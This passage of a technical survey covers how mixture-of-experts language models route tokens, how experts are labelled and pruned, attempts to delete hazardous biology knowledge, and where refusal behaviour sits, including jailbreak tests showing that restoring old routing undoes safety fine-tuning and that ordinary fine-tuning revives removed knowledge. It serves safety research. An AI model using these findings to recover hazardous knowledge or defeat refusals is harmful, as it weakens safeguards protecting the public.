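The useful evidence is that the router reliably selected the expert on matching prompts, and that the expert was often the largest contributor to the target. In most test cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors of the 64 experts in its layer. This is unsurprising, because OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per token and the others contribute zero, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all will be in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the expert did not run in 80 per cent of cases, which is also unsurprising because an average OLMoE expert does not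 run for 87.5 per cent of tokens.

The paper calls this causal attribution, but the researchers did not change anything in the model. Suppose an expert adds 2 to the score for "room", but a later layer would make up the difference if that expert were removed. Removing it would then leave the score unchanged. An expert in an early layer might add nothing directly to the score but supply information that later layers depend on. Only an ablation, which removes the expert's output and reruns the rest of the model, can detect either case. Herbst and colleagues recommend ablations before anyone relies on the labels.

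### Unions of unrelated features

Sparse autoencoders, introduced in the last section, do not need a list of concepts in advance. They turn a vector x into a much longer list of numbers, z, set all but the s largest to zero and try to rebuild x from those few:

$$z = \text{Top}_s\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both matrices to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each position in z is a candidate feature, and researchers work out its meaning from the passages where it is active. For OLMoE, *RouterInterp* uses 32,768 features, of which 32 are active for each token. An autoencoder may still split one concept between several features or miss part of the original vector.

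*RouterInterp* applies autoencoders to the residual stream before each layer's attention, so its features describe what leads the router to select an expert rather than what the expert returns. For each expert, the method estimates how much each active feature contributes to the margin between the expert's score and the score it needs to be selected. It then favours features that contribute more when the expert runs than when it does not.

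The paper uses these features to test two hypotheses. If an expert specialises in one domain, its most predictive features should have related meanings. Under what the paper calls superposed specialisation, an expert serves a union of unrelated features instead. To decide between them, the researchers counted how many of about 50 groups of meanings each expert's top 20 features fell into. Twenty features placed at random in 50 groups of equal size would occupy, on average,

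$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

groups. The average was 10.8 for layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. An expert's features are therefore more related than a random selection, but much less so than a single domain would suggest. In gpt-oss-20b, for instance, one expert in layer 12 responds to bruises and other injuries, to code and scientific notation, to the endings of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes.

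Both reference points are rough. An expert that specialises in medicine could still have features in several of the 50 groups, such as drugs, diseases and anatomy, so a count of 1 is a very strict definition of a domain. The random count would be below 16.6 if the groups differed in size. The method also assigns each feature to only one expert, which could make experts look more scattered if related features were assigned to other experts. Shuffling the actual features among the experts would give a better baseline.

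We have reason to expect each expert to handle some mix of subjects. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much, just as features that rarely occur together can share the same few numbers. Load balancing over small batches also encourages mixing, because it spreads each subject over many experts.

### Explaining ordinary routing

*RouterInterp* also turns the features into written explanations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 receives passages for up to 45 features per expert, including some where a feature is active but the expert does not run. It then describes when the expert runs, listing separate cases where necessary. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses the description to judge 15 passages where the expert runs and 85 where it does not.

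The researchers put the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues through the same test.

| Method | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering that the expert runs | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Looking up the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.342 | 0.299 |
| Labels from the strongest activations | 0.305 | 0.383 |
| Explanations from autoencoder features | 0.602 | 0.492 |

The longer explanations do much better, which supports the idea that one short label cannot cover an expert's routing, but they are still far from complete. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.47, so more than half of the passages GPT-5.6 Luna accepted based on the explanation were wrong.

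The labels' F1 scores fall from above 0.8 to about 0.3 partly because of how they are scored. Suppose a label leads the scorer to accept 80 per cent of the passages where the expert runs and 20 per cent of those where it does not. With 10 passages of each kind, F1 is 0.80. With 15 where the expert runs and 85 where it does not, the scorer accepts 12 correct passages and 17 wrong ones, and F1 falls to 0.55. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on the set with 10 of each.

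Differences in testing also help explain the drop to 0.3. *RouterInterp* uses a stricter scorer, which rejects passages that merely share a token with the label. It also tests labels on ordinary passages, whereas Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested each label using only the expert's top 40 snippets out of 62,500. The full set of snippets contains 2 million tokens, of which an average OLMoE expert would process about 250,000. On ordinary passages, the labels for 19 per cent of the OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

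### A Java expert

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, a ByteDance study dated November 2026, trained autoencoders on the output of three expert layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used just over a million features per layer. Because a layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, they could split the activation of any feature exactly:

$$z_f = \sum_{i\in T} g_i\,(a_f\cdot \text{FFN}_i(h)) + b_f$$

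Here a_f is the feature's row in the encoder matrix and b_f is a constant. In the worked example from the first section, expert 1 returned (1, 0) with a weight of 0.73, and expert 2 returned (0, 4) with a weight of 0.27. For a feature with a_f = (1, 1), expert 1 contributes 0.73 and expert 2 contributes 1.08, or 40 and 60 per cent of the total before b_f is added.

Zhuo and colleagues averaged these shares over a large body of text, counting only positive contributions. They called an expert dominant for a feature if its share was at least 20 per cent. In layer 30, 62 per cent of the features had exactly one dominant expert. The top contributor to an active feature supplied 51 per cent of the activation on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23 per cent. Uneven router weights alone therefore don't explain the concentration.

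They then sampled up to 2,000 of the features that each expert dominated and had GPT-5.5 describe them. For four experts in layer 30, they also had the model judge how many of the descriptions fitted a theme.

| Expert | Theme | Share on theme | Share among other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
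| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These experts differ from the rest of the layer, and the comparison with other experts' features shows that GPT-5.5 was not accepting everything. But the researchers chose each theme after reading the descriptions, and they report these percentages for only four of the layer's 128 experts. One other expert looks more like a union of unrelated features, with descriptions about both programming algorithms and physical fitness.

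The percentages are shares of features, not tokens, so 86.7 per cent does not mean that most of expert 50's activity concerns Java. Suppose an expert dominates 900 Java features, each active once per million tokens, and 100 general features, each active 1,000 times per million. Then 90 per cent of its features concern Java, but they account for less than 1 per cent of the activity. Something similar happens with the expert for algorithms and fitness, which receives the most total router weight on function words such as "the", "and" and "of".

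### How the accounts can fit together

All three findings could be true of the same expert. Its strongest contributions may fit a narrow description, such as closing brackets. Most of the distinct features it writes may belong to one subfield. The router may still send it a broad mix of tokens, most of which the expert changes only slightly. *RouterInterp* has to explain the whole mix, so it will find more variety than a method that looks only at the strongest contributions.

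Unrelated inputs may need similar processing. For example, formulas in physics and economics both need their brackets closed. The inputs to an expert that closes brackets would seem unrelated, but its outputs would be consistent. *RouterInterp* does not establish whether experts group tokens by similar meaning or by similar processing.

Some of the difference may come from the models. The layers that *RouterInterp* examines have 64 experts in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, whereas the Java expert is one of 128. When a layer has more experts, each can cover less. Comparing the methods on one layer of one model would remove this uncertainty.

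None of this shows how much the weaker contributions matter. A label for the strongest ones is a good summary of what the expert does if the weaker ones hardly affect predictions, but it describes a small and unrepresentative part if the weaker ones add up to most of the expert's effect.

### An experiment that could decide

Ablation could measure this. A researcher would take a random sample of all the tokens one expert receives, so that its peaks appear in their natural proportion. At each token, they would replace the expert's output with its average over the sample and rerun the later layers. The other experts in the layer would keep their weights, so that no replacement expert could distort the result. The rise in loss on the next few tokens would measure the damage.

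The researcher would then measure how much of the damage falls on tokens that fit a label written from separate text. Suppose the label fits 1 per cent of the tokens. If those tokens account for 80 per cent of the damage, the expert mainly performs the narrow task, even though the label predicts its routing badly. If they account for 10 per cent and the rest is spread over several unrelated groups, the union is the better description. The same data could test Zhuo and colleagues' prediction that removing an expert should chiefly affect the features it dominates.

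As with the Standing Committee, the test needs a control. The researcher could remove another selected expert with a contribution of about the same size on the same tokens. If the damage followed the same pattern, it would reflect which tokens are easily disrupted rather than what the first expert does.

A second intervention would show whether an expert does the same computation on unrelated inputs. For example, a researcher could replace the expert's output at tokens about injuries with its average output for tokens about electronics. If the model's predictions were about as accurate as with the average for injuries, the expert would be doing much the same thing for both groups, but if they were clearly worse, it would be doing different things. Both tests should cover every expert in several layers, because testing only those with the clearest labels would probably favour the narrow-task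 account.

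## Removing experts, and training groups that work alone

A router can select an expert thousands of times even if the model doesn't depend on it, because another expert might do the same work if that one were removed. Removing experts tests whether the model depends on them, and it also saves memory.

Deleting an expert outright, which engineers call pruning, changes the rest of the layer's computation, unlike the ablation proposed in the last section. The router selects the next expert in its ranking, and the weights change. In the layer from the first section, experts 1 and 2 returned (1, 0) and (0, 4) with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Without expert 2, expert 3 runs instead, and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. If expert 3 returns (2, 0), the routed output changes from (0.73, 1.08) to (1.12, 0). The damage depends on the replacement as well as on the deleted expert, so a model can lose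 a frequently used expert with little damage if the next one returns something similar.

### Needed, or only selected

Suppose that removing ten experts that receive a lot of legal text lowers a model's score on a law exam by 8 points. Removing random experts would be a weak control, as with the Standing Committee. A stronger control is to remove ten other experts that the router selects just as often for legal text but that also serve other subjects. If this also lowers the score by 8 points, heavy use explains the damage. The researcher also has to test other subjects, because if removing the first ten experts lowers the scores on all of them, those experts may do something every text requires.

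In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran part of this test on DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer. They ranked each layer's experts by total router weight on mathematics, code and science questions. They then removed the experts that were in the top 128 for one subject but not for the others.

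| Experts removed | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Code only | 78.7 | 55.7 | 71.7 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 61.1 | 59.1 |

Each removal lowered the score on its own subject by 8 to 12 points and changed the other scores by little more than 2, which rules out general damage. But without a frequency-matched control, the experiment cannot separate specialisation from use, because the researchers picked experts that one subject uses heavily and the others use lightly. Even if all experts were interchangeable, removing the ones that mathematics uses most would lower the mathematics score most.

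DeepSeek-R1 also kept most of its ability without its mathematics-only experts, still solving two thirds of the problems in a difficult competition. The removed experts had helped, but other parts of the model also contributed to the skill.

### Super experts

A few experts are indispensable but don't specialise in anything. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, looked for experts with extreme outputs by recording the largest value in each expert's output over a sample of text. A super expert must rank in the top 0.5 per cent on this measure, exceed a tenth of the model's highest value, and belong to a layer where extreme values build up in the residual stream. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts qualify, with values of 744, 540 and 430, while the fourth-highest value is 63.5.

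| Model | Super experts removed | Average score, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 67.8, 49.4 | 3.84, 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3, 43.9 | 6.31, 10.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2, 55.0 | 8.70, 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.6, 1.8 | 3.33, 5.18 |

Removing randomly chosen experts instead changed these averages by less than 0.2 points. (DeepSeek-R1 took a harder set of tests than the others.)

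This happens because of how attention works. Attention weights over earlier tokens must sum to one, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Models learn to put the surplus weight on a token that contributes almost nothing, often the first, which researchers call an attention sink. That token is marked by enormous values in its hidden state, which Su and colleagues traced to the super experts. When they removed all three from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the values disappeared and the sinks collapsed, so attention mixed in material that the model would otherwise ignore.

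The same experts qualified as super experts on web text, school mathematics, code and Chinese exam questions, and they stayed the same after post-training. So severe damage from removing an expert is not evidence that the expert holds knowledge of a subject. Super experts do not explain all such damage. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has them only in layers 3 and 4, but masking the Standing Committee in much later layers also ruined its answers.

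Perplexity is a poor measure of the harm from removing experts. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose by little more than half, yet the model solved none of the competition problems. One likely reason is that small errors at each token accumulate over a long chain of reasoning.

### How pruning methods rank experts

The obvious way to prune is to count how often the router selects each expert and delete the least used. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, argue that this ignores how much an expert contributes when it runs. If the router replaces expert j with expert i, the replacement error is at most

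$$g_j\left(\lVert \text{FFN}_j(h)\rVert + \lVert \text{FFN}_i(h)\rVert\right)$$

The replacement differs from token to token, so they minimise the part they can measure. Their method, REAP, scores each expert by its average contribution over the set Xⱼ of tokens that select it:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{h\in X_j} g_j\,\lVert \text{FFN}_j(h)\rVert$$

EASY-EP, the method of Dong and colleagues, uses the same product but adds it up instead of averaging:

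$$I_j = \sum_{h\in X_j} g_j\,\lVert \text{FFN}_j(h)\rVert\,\left(1-\cos(h,\tilde h)\right)$$

The last factor compares the hidden state before the routed experts, h, with the hidden state after them, h̃, so tokens that the layer hardly changes get little weight.

Summing experts' contributions and averaging them can remove different experts. Suppose expert A contributes 0.1 on each of 1,000 tokens and expert B contributes 2 on each of 10. Counting selections would remove B, as would summing contributions, since A totals 100 and B totals 20. REAP averages over the tokens each expert processes, so it would remove A. Averaging protects rarely used experts that have a strong effect, which suits a model that has to remain general-purpose. Summing suits a model with one job, provided the sample text represents that job.

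Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts in each layer of several models without further training. For the results below, they ranked the experts on text that included code.

| Model | Test | Full model | Half removed by frequency | Half removed by REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Code generation | 55.8 | 45.2 | 54.1 |
| | Multiple choice | 72.1 | 48.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Code generation | 63.6 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
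| | Multiple choice | 75.0 | 50.6 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 | Code generation | 63.1 | 5.6 | 62.4 |
| | Multiple choice | 78.0 | 43.9 | 64.3 |
| | Tool use over several turns | 35.5 | 0.3 | 16.4 |

Kimi K2, a predecessor of Kimi K3, has about a trillion parameters. When REAP deleted half its experts, its score on code fell by less than a point, but its score on multiple-choice questions fell by about 14 points and its score on tool use over several turns fell by more than half. The deleted experts were nearly redundant for writing code, but not for everything the model could do. When the researchers ranked experts on general web text instead, code generation scores collapsed, in some cases to zero.

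The near-zero scores after frequency pruning look more like a general breakdown of the models than a loss of knowledge. The pruning may have deleted a super expert, which would have a low count because it acts on only a few special tokens. Checking this would require comparing the deleted experts with a list of super experts.

Some methods merge similar experts instead of deleting any. Suppose the router mixes two experts in the ratio 9 to 1 for one token and 1 to 9 for another. A merged expert that averages the two gives both tokens an equal mixture, and no fixed average can fit both. Lasby and colleagues show that the resulting error grows as the mixing ratio varies more and as the experts differ more. Merging preserved performance better on multiple-choice tests than on text generation. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one merging method beat REAP on multiple choice, 54.2 to 50.3, but its creative-writing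 score fell from 81.1 to 0.8. A different merging method scored 72.5 on creative writing, slightly above REAP.

### Keeping half the experts for one subject

EASY-EP needs only 25 questions from a subject. Dong and colleagues let the full model answer them, then rank the experts on the questions and answers together. When they kept 128 of DeepSeek-R1's 256 experts per layer, the model averaged 66.6 over eight tests, against 67.2 for the full model. Ranking the experts by frequency gave 31.6, and choosing them at random gave 17.4. The smaller model fits on one server with eight H800 chips instead of two servers, and it produced about three times as much text for the same hardware.

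With only 64 experts per layer, the average for EASY-EP fell to 45.2. Frequency ranking gave 2.6, slightly worse than random selection. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model of the same architecture that does not write out long reasoning, was sturdier. Frequency ranking still gave 31.7 with 64 experts, and EASY-EP gave 49.2, against 54.1 for the full model. (Several baseline scores are identical to two decimals for the two models, which looks like a copying error, so small gaps between the baselines mean little.)

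Random selection is a weaker baseline than it appears. DeepSeek-R1 has ten super experts. If all of them are routed experts, a random half of each layer would include all ten only about one time in a thousand. The collapse under random selection may therefore come mostly from broken attention sinks, which would make it weak evidence about where mathematics is stored. A better control would keep the super experts and choose the rest at random.

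The losses on other subjects are more informative. Each row below keeps the 128 experts per layer chosen for one subject.

| Experts chosen for | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | USMLE (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| Coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 |

A model that keeps only the experts chosen for science still does fairly well in medicine and mathematics, while one that keeps only the coding experts loses half its mathematics score. Related subjects rely on more of the same experts. Choosing 128 experts for all the subjects at once kept an average score of 61.5, so many of those experts are useful for more than one subject.

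Ranking experts on text about the right subject is not enough by itself. When the ranking used pre-training text from the same field instead of questions and answers, the AIME score was 29.3, and with general web text it was zero. Ranking on the questions alone gave 66.0, compared with 77.3 for the answers alone. This fits the earlier finding that a model's routing on a prompt may not predict its routing while it generates a response.

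### One expert in place of six

Pruning tests whether a layer can do without some of its stored experts. Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, studied whether a token needs all the experts selected for it. They worked mainly with DeepSeekMoE, which runs 6 of 64 routed experts per token along with two shared ones. They compared the hidden state after adding all six experts' outputs with the state after adding only the highest-weighted one, and found a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 in some layers. Perplexity rose by about 5 per cent when the model ran only one routed expert per token.

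The similarity is weak evidence, because both hidden states include the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0), the top expert adds (0, 1) and the six experts together add (0, −1). The top expert's output is the opposite of the combined output, yet the hidden states, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Comparing the experts' outputs without the residual stream would be a fair test.

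The change in perplexity is better evidence because it reflects the model's predictions. It suggests that the lower-ranked experts add little for most tokens of ordinary text. But the 5 per cent may refer to the logarithm of perplexity, which is what the accompanying plot shows. In that case, a perplexity of 10 would rise to 11.2 instead of 10.5. The super-expert results also show that a modest change in perplexity can accompany a collapse in reasoning.

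Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that their findings could guide pruning, but they did not test this. Running one expert instead of six would reduce computation but not memory use, because the top expert changes from token to token. Even if some experts are redundant for each token, every expert could still be needed for some token.

### Training groups to work alone

Pruning is limited by how training happened to divide the work among the experts. Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of California, Berkeley, changed the training of their model, EMO, to produce a usable division. They assumed that the tokens in a document usually belong to one subject, so during training the router must select experts for all of a document's tokens from a pool that those tokens share.

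For a document of T tokens, the router first computes its usual probabilities pₜ for every token. The pool D consists of the d experts with the highest average probability:

$$D = \text{Top}_d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The router then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the rest and selects k experts for each token as usual:

$$\hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j\in D}p_t(j)} \quad \text{for } i \in D$$

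A document with three tokens shows the effect, with four experts, k = 1 and a pool of two.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Free choice | Choice within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.20 | | |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The third token would have gone to expert 4 but now goes to expert 1, with a weight of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Over many documents, experts that share pools learn to work together, without anyone labelling the subjects.

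Models trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts did well when the researchers kept 32 experts and worse when they kept any other number, including all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore draw the pool size d at random for each document, from k up to the number of routed experts. The table gives MMLU scores without fine-tuning.

| Pool size in training | 8 experts kept | 16 | 32 | 64 | All 128 |
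|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

The pool rule conflicts with balancing inside micro-batches, which pushes each document's tokens across all the experts. Training with both was unstable, so EMO uses the global balancing that Qiu and colleagues recommend.

### What EMO keeps and what it costs

The main EMO model has 1 billion active and 14 billion total parameters, with 127 routed experts and one shared expert per layer. Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase, and trained a standard model of the same design on the same data. For each group of subjects in MMLU, they ranked the experts on sample questions and kept only the best. With 25 per cent of the experts, EMO's score fell by about 1 point and the standard model's by about 10. With 12.5 per cent,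 the scores fell by about 3 and 15 points. The standard model scored 42.4 with all its experts and guessing gives 25, so the 15-point drop removed most of its advantage over guessing.

The 25 per cent version has roughly 3.6 billion parameters, counting the parts that every token uses. In shorter training runs of 130 billion tokens, it matched or beat a 32-expert model trained from scratch. The ranking method made little difference for EMO, and a single prompt with a few worked examples was enough to pick a good subset. For the standard model, choosing experts with EASY-EP worked better than using router probabilities, but scores still fell steeply. Larger standard models may lose less than this one. DeepSeek-V3-0324 lost only about 5 points on average when EASY-EP was used to keep a quarter of its experts, although DeepSeek-R1 lost 22.

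The headline averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of leftover subjects on which EMO's subsets did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues excluded it because it is not a specific task, and they read the poor result as a sign that the groups hold separate abilities. That interpretation is reasonable, but it also means that a subset is a bad choice for an operator whose users ask about many different subjects.

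The full model pays a small price for this modularity.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests of generated answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO probably loses some performance relative to the standard model, most of all where the model has to write its answer, although Wang and colleagues describe the two as matching. The gaps are small, but the shorter runs show the same pattern, with EMO ahead on MMLU and behind on the other four rows. Nobody has reported whether the loss shrinks or grows in models of a useful size.

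The groups also differ from those in a standard model. When the researchers clustered tokens by their routing, the standard model's clusters had labels such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's had labels such as health, film reviews and US politics. Part of this follows from the training rule, which makes a document's tokens share a pool of experts. The rule does not force two documents about health to share a pool, so the model learned that part of the grouping.

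Developers may not have to train a modular model from scratch. Wang and colleagues took a standard model trained on a trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only during the final 50 billion. Keeping only a quarter of the experts then lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO and about 10 without the rule. They also fine-tuned a 32-expert subset separately and put it back into the full model, which improved but did not perform as well as the subset alone. These early results suggest that modular training could become a stage of post-training.

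### Subjects assigned in advance

EMO's developers contrast it with methods that choose the subjects beforehand. Branch-Train-MiX (Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) combines separately trained language models into one mixture-of-experts model. FlexOlmo (Shi and colleagues, 2025) also gives experts their own predefined portions of the data. Because developers know where each expert came from, they can use or leave out its subject without first searching for the right group.

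The drawback is that someone has to define the fields and label the text. Wang and colleagues object that labels are often ambiguous, that fixed fields fit new tasks badly and that the division limits the combined model. The last objection is plausible and consistent with Falke and colleagues' finding that assigning every token by language gave a higher loss than assigning only some that way. But the EMO experiments include neither Branch-Train-MiX nor FlexOlmo, so they do not show which approach gives the better model.

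An operator who wants a small model for biology can let the groups emerge and pick the useful ones, but one who wants to guarantee that a certain dataset or capability is absent has a stronger reason to decide in advance where it goes.

### Disabling hazardous knowledge

Wang and colleagues suggest that operators could disable groups of EMO's experts, such as those for gambling or adult content in an application for children, or expose biomedical knowledge only under certain conditions. They did not test this, and their main results do not imply that it would work, because they show that a group can answer questions in its field without the others. Disabling a group stops the model from answering those questions only if the remaining groups cannot answer them. The table for DeepSeek-R1 is discouraging, since removing the science-only experts left a GPQA score of 59.1, far above the 25 that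 guessing would give.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a more deliberate version at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their method, REX, starts from a trained model and tries to move hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can delete. Earlier methods, such as Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing, require training from scratch because they confine chosen data to certain parameters while the model first learns it.

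REX adds eight experts to every layer. They start as copies of the experts whose selection frequency rises most from general text to hazardous text, and REX scales down the originals to weaken them. The router then trains on both kinds of text, but the new experts train only on hazardous text and the old experts only on general text. During training on general text, REX sets the new experts' scores to −∞ so that no token can use them. Two penalties also steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts and general tokens away from them. After training, the new experts received 65 to 76 per cent of the routing weight on the biology text.

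The developer then deletes the new experts and cleans up the remaining model with RMU, an existing unlearning method. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces hidden states pointing in a random direction, while general text still produces the usual ones. The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25 per cent. These are the scores for biology.

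| Treatment | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU on the original model | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deletion and RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU on the original, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Deletion and RMU, experts restored for fine-tuning, then deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

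Deleting the experts left about two thirds of the above-chance score in two models and more than four fifths in the third. Even after training designed to collect the knowledge in one place, most of what the test measures remained available elsewhere in the models.

Jin and colleagues' headline figure is that deletion lowers the Qwen model's score by 48.4 points, from 80.8 to 32.4. Both versions compared had already been through RMU outside the new experts, so the figure measures how much the new experts restore to a model whose other parts RMU has disrupted. In Intern-S2 before RMU, deletion lowered the score by 15.1 points, from 79.4 to 64.3.

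As a control on that model, they removed eight original experts per layer, in five random draws. This left the biology score at 78.9, so the new experts matter more than an arbitrary eight. The control was not matched for how often the experts are used, because eight random experts out of 256 handle a small share of the biology text and the new ones handle most of it. But the MMLU score was about 82 after either removal, which shows that the damage was selective.

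### Recovering what was removed

Unlearning methods have a poor record when training continues. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. RMU alone lost nearly all its effect, even though they had removed the life-science material from the instructions.

The best REX result, 42.8 for the Qwen model, requires the developer to restore the deleted experts before fine-tuning, so that they absorb whatever the training revives, and to delete them again before release. Someone who downloads the public model does not have those experts, so the row without restoration is closer to their situation. In that row, the score rose from 32.4 to 63.0. For both Qwen and Intern-S2, the score after fine-tuning without restoration was almost exactly what deletion without RMU had reached, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning undid the RMU cleanup but left the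 effect of deletion.

After the same fine-tuning, the models with deleted experts still scored about 16 points lower than those that had only been through RMU. On the cybersecurity questions the advantage was smaller, between 2 and 9 points. But the fine-tuning was a mild test because it used harmless instructions. An attacker would train on hazardous biology itself, and a score of 63 after the milder training gives little reason to expect much resistance to that.

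Deletion also removes legitimate knowledge. For the Qwen model, MMLU fell from 82.4 in the original to 77.2 after deletion and RMU. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of the questions but account for 57 to 75 per cent of the decrease across the three models. Intern-S2 scored 68.2 on those subjects, compared with 85.8 after RMU alone.

A company that serves the model itself can mask the experts for most users and enable them for authorised ones. Jin and colleagues found that masking gave nearly the same scores as deletion. If the weights are open, anyone who has the file can undo the masking, so the developer has to delete the experts before release. The knowledge left in the remaining parameters is still released with the model.

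## Checking where refusals and other safety behaviour sit

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those asking how to build a weapon. If the router in a sparse model sent these requests to a few dedicated refusal experts, an evaluator could check the model's safety by monitoring the router, and a developer could preserve that safety by protecting those experts.

This picture combines three claims that need different evidence:

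- The router selects some experts more often on harmful prompts. Counting selections can show this.
- The model needs certain experts in order to refuse. Showing this takes an intervention, such as removing them.
- The model is aligned, which means roughly that it behaves as intended in the situations it will meet. Only tests of its behaviour can support this.

None of these claims implies the next. An expert that handles the vocabulary of explosives would run often on requests for bomb instructions and also on questions about quarrying, and removing it might not affect refusals. A model that needs certain experts to refuse may still refuse harmful requests only when they are phrased plainly, or it may refuse them but lie in answer to harmless ones. A loss of refusals after removing an expert also doesn't show that the expert was dedicated to refusing, because deleting a super expert, for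 example, damages almost everything a model writes.

### Routing on harmful and harmless prompts

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared routing on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. For the last five tokens of each prompt, they recorded the highest-scoring expert in every layer. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, most experts scored highest about equally often on both kinds of prompt, but a few differed a lot. In Mixtral, the differences were less concentrated in a few experts.

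Counting only the top expert exaggerates the concentration. gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per token, and the first has on average only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, the entropy of expert use rose by 38 per cent, and they concluded that the apparent concentration largely disappears. Part of that rise is automatic, because the entropy can be zero when one expert is counted per token but can't be below 2 bits when four are. The nearly equal weights are still reason enough to count all four.

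Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in subject as well as intent, so a difference in routing between them may reflect only the subject. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study that probes models for weaknesses, found that routing largely follows topic and that safety behaviour can be altered with little change in routing.

### Safety training that changes the route

Safety training often means further training on harmful prompts paired with refusals. In a sparse model, this can reduce the training error by teaching the experts that used to answer such prompts to refuse, or by teaching the router to send the prompts to experts that already do. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the rerouting an alignment shortcut. Rerouting doesn't fix the original experts, so a harmful prompt that still reaches them may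 get a harmful answer.

To test for this, they fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse three published kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a refusal. They then ran the fine-tuned model with the original model's choice of experts while it processed each jailbreak, and with its own choice while it generated the answer. They repeated this with a model trained by their own method, RASA. The table shows the share of responses judged harmless.

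| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Restoring the old routing lowered the fully fine-tuned model's score by 0.38 to 0.46, but RASA's by only 0.04 to 0.06. The fully fine-tuned model kept 27 to 49 per cent of its improvement, so full fine-tuning had partly repaired the experts. Mixtral's score fell by a similar amount, about 0.4.

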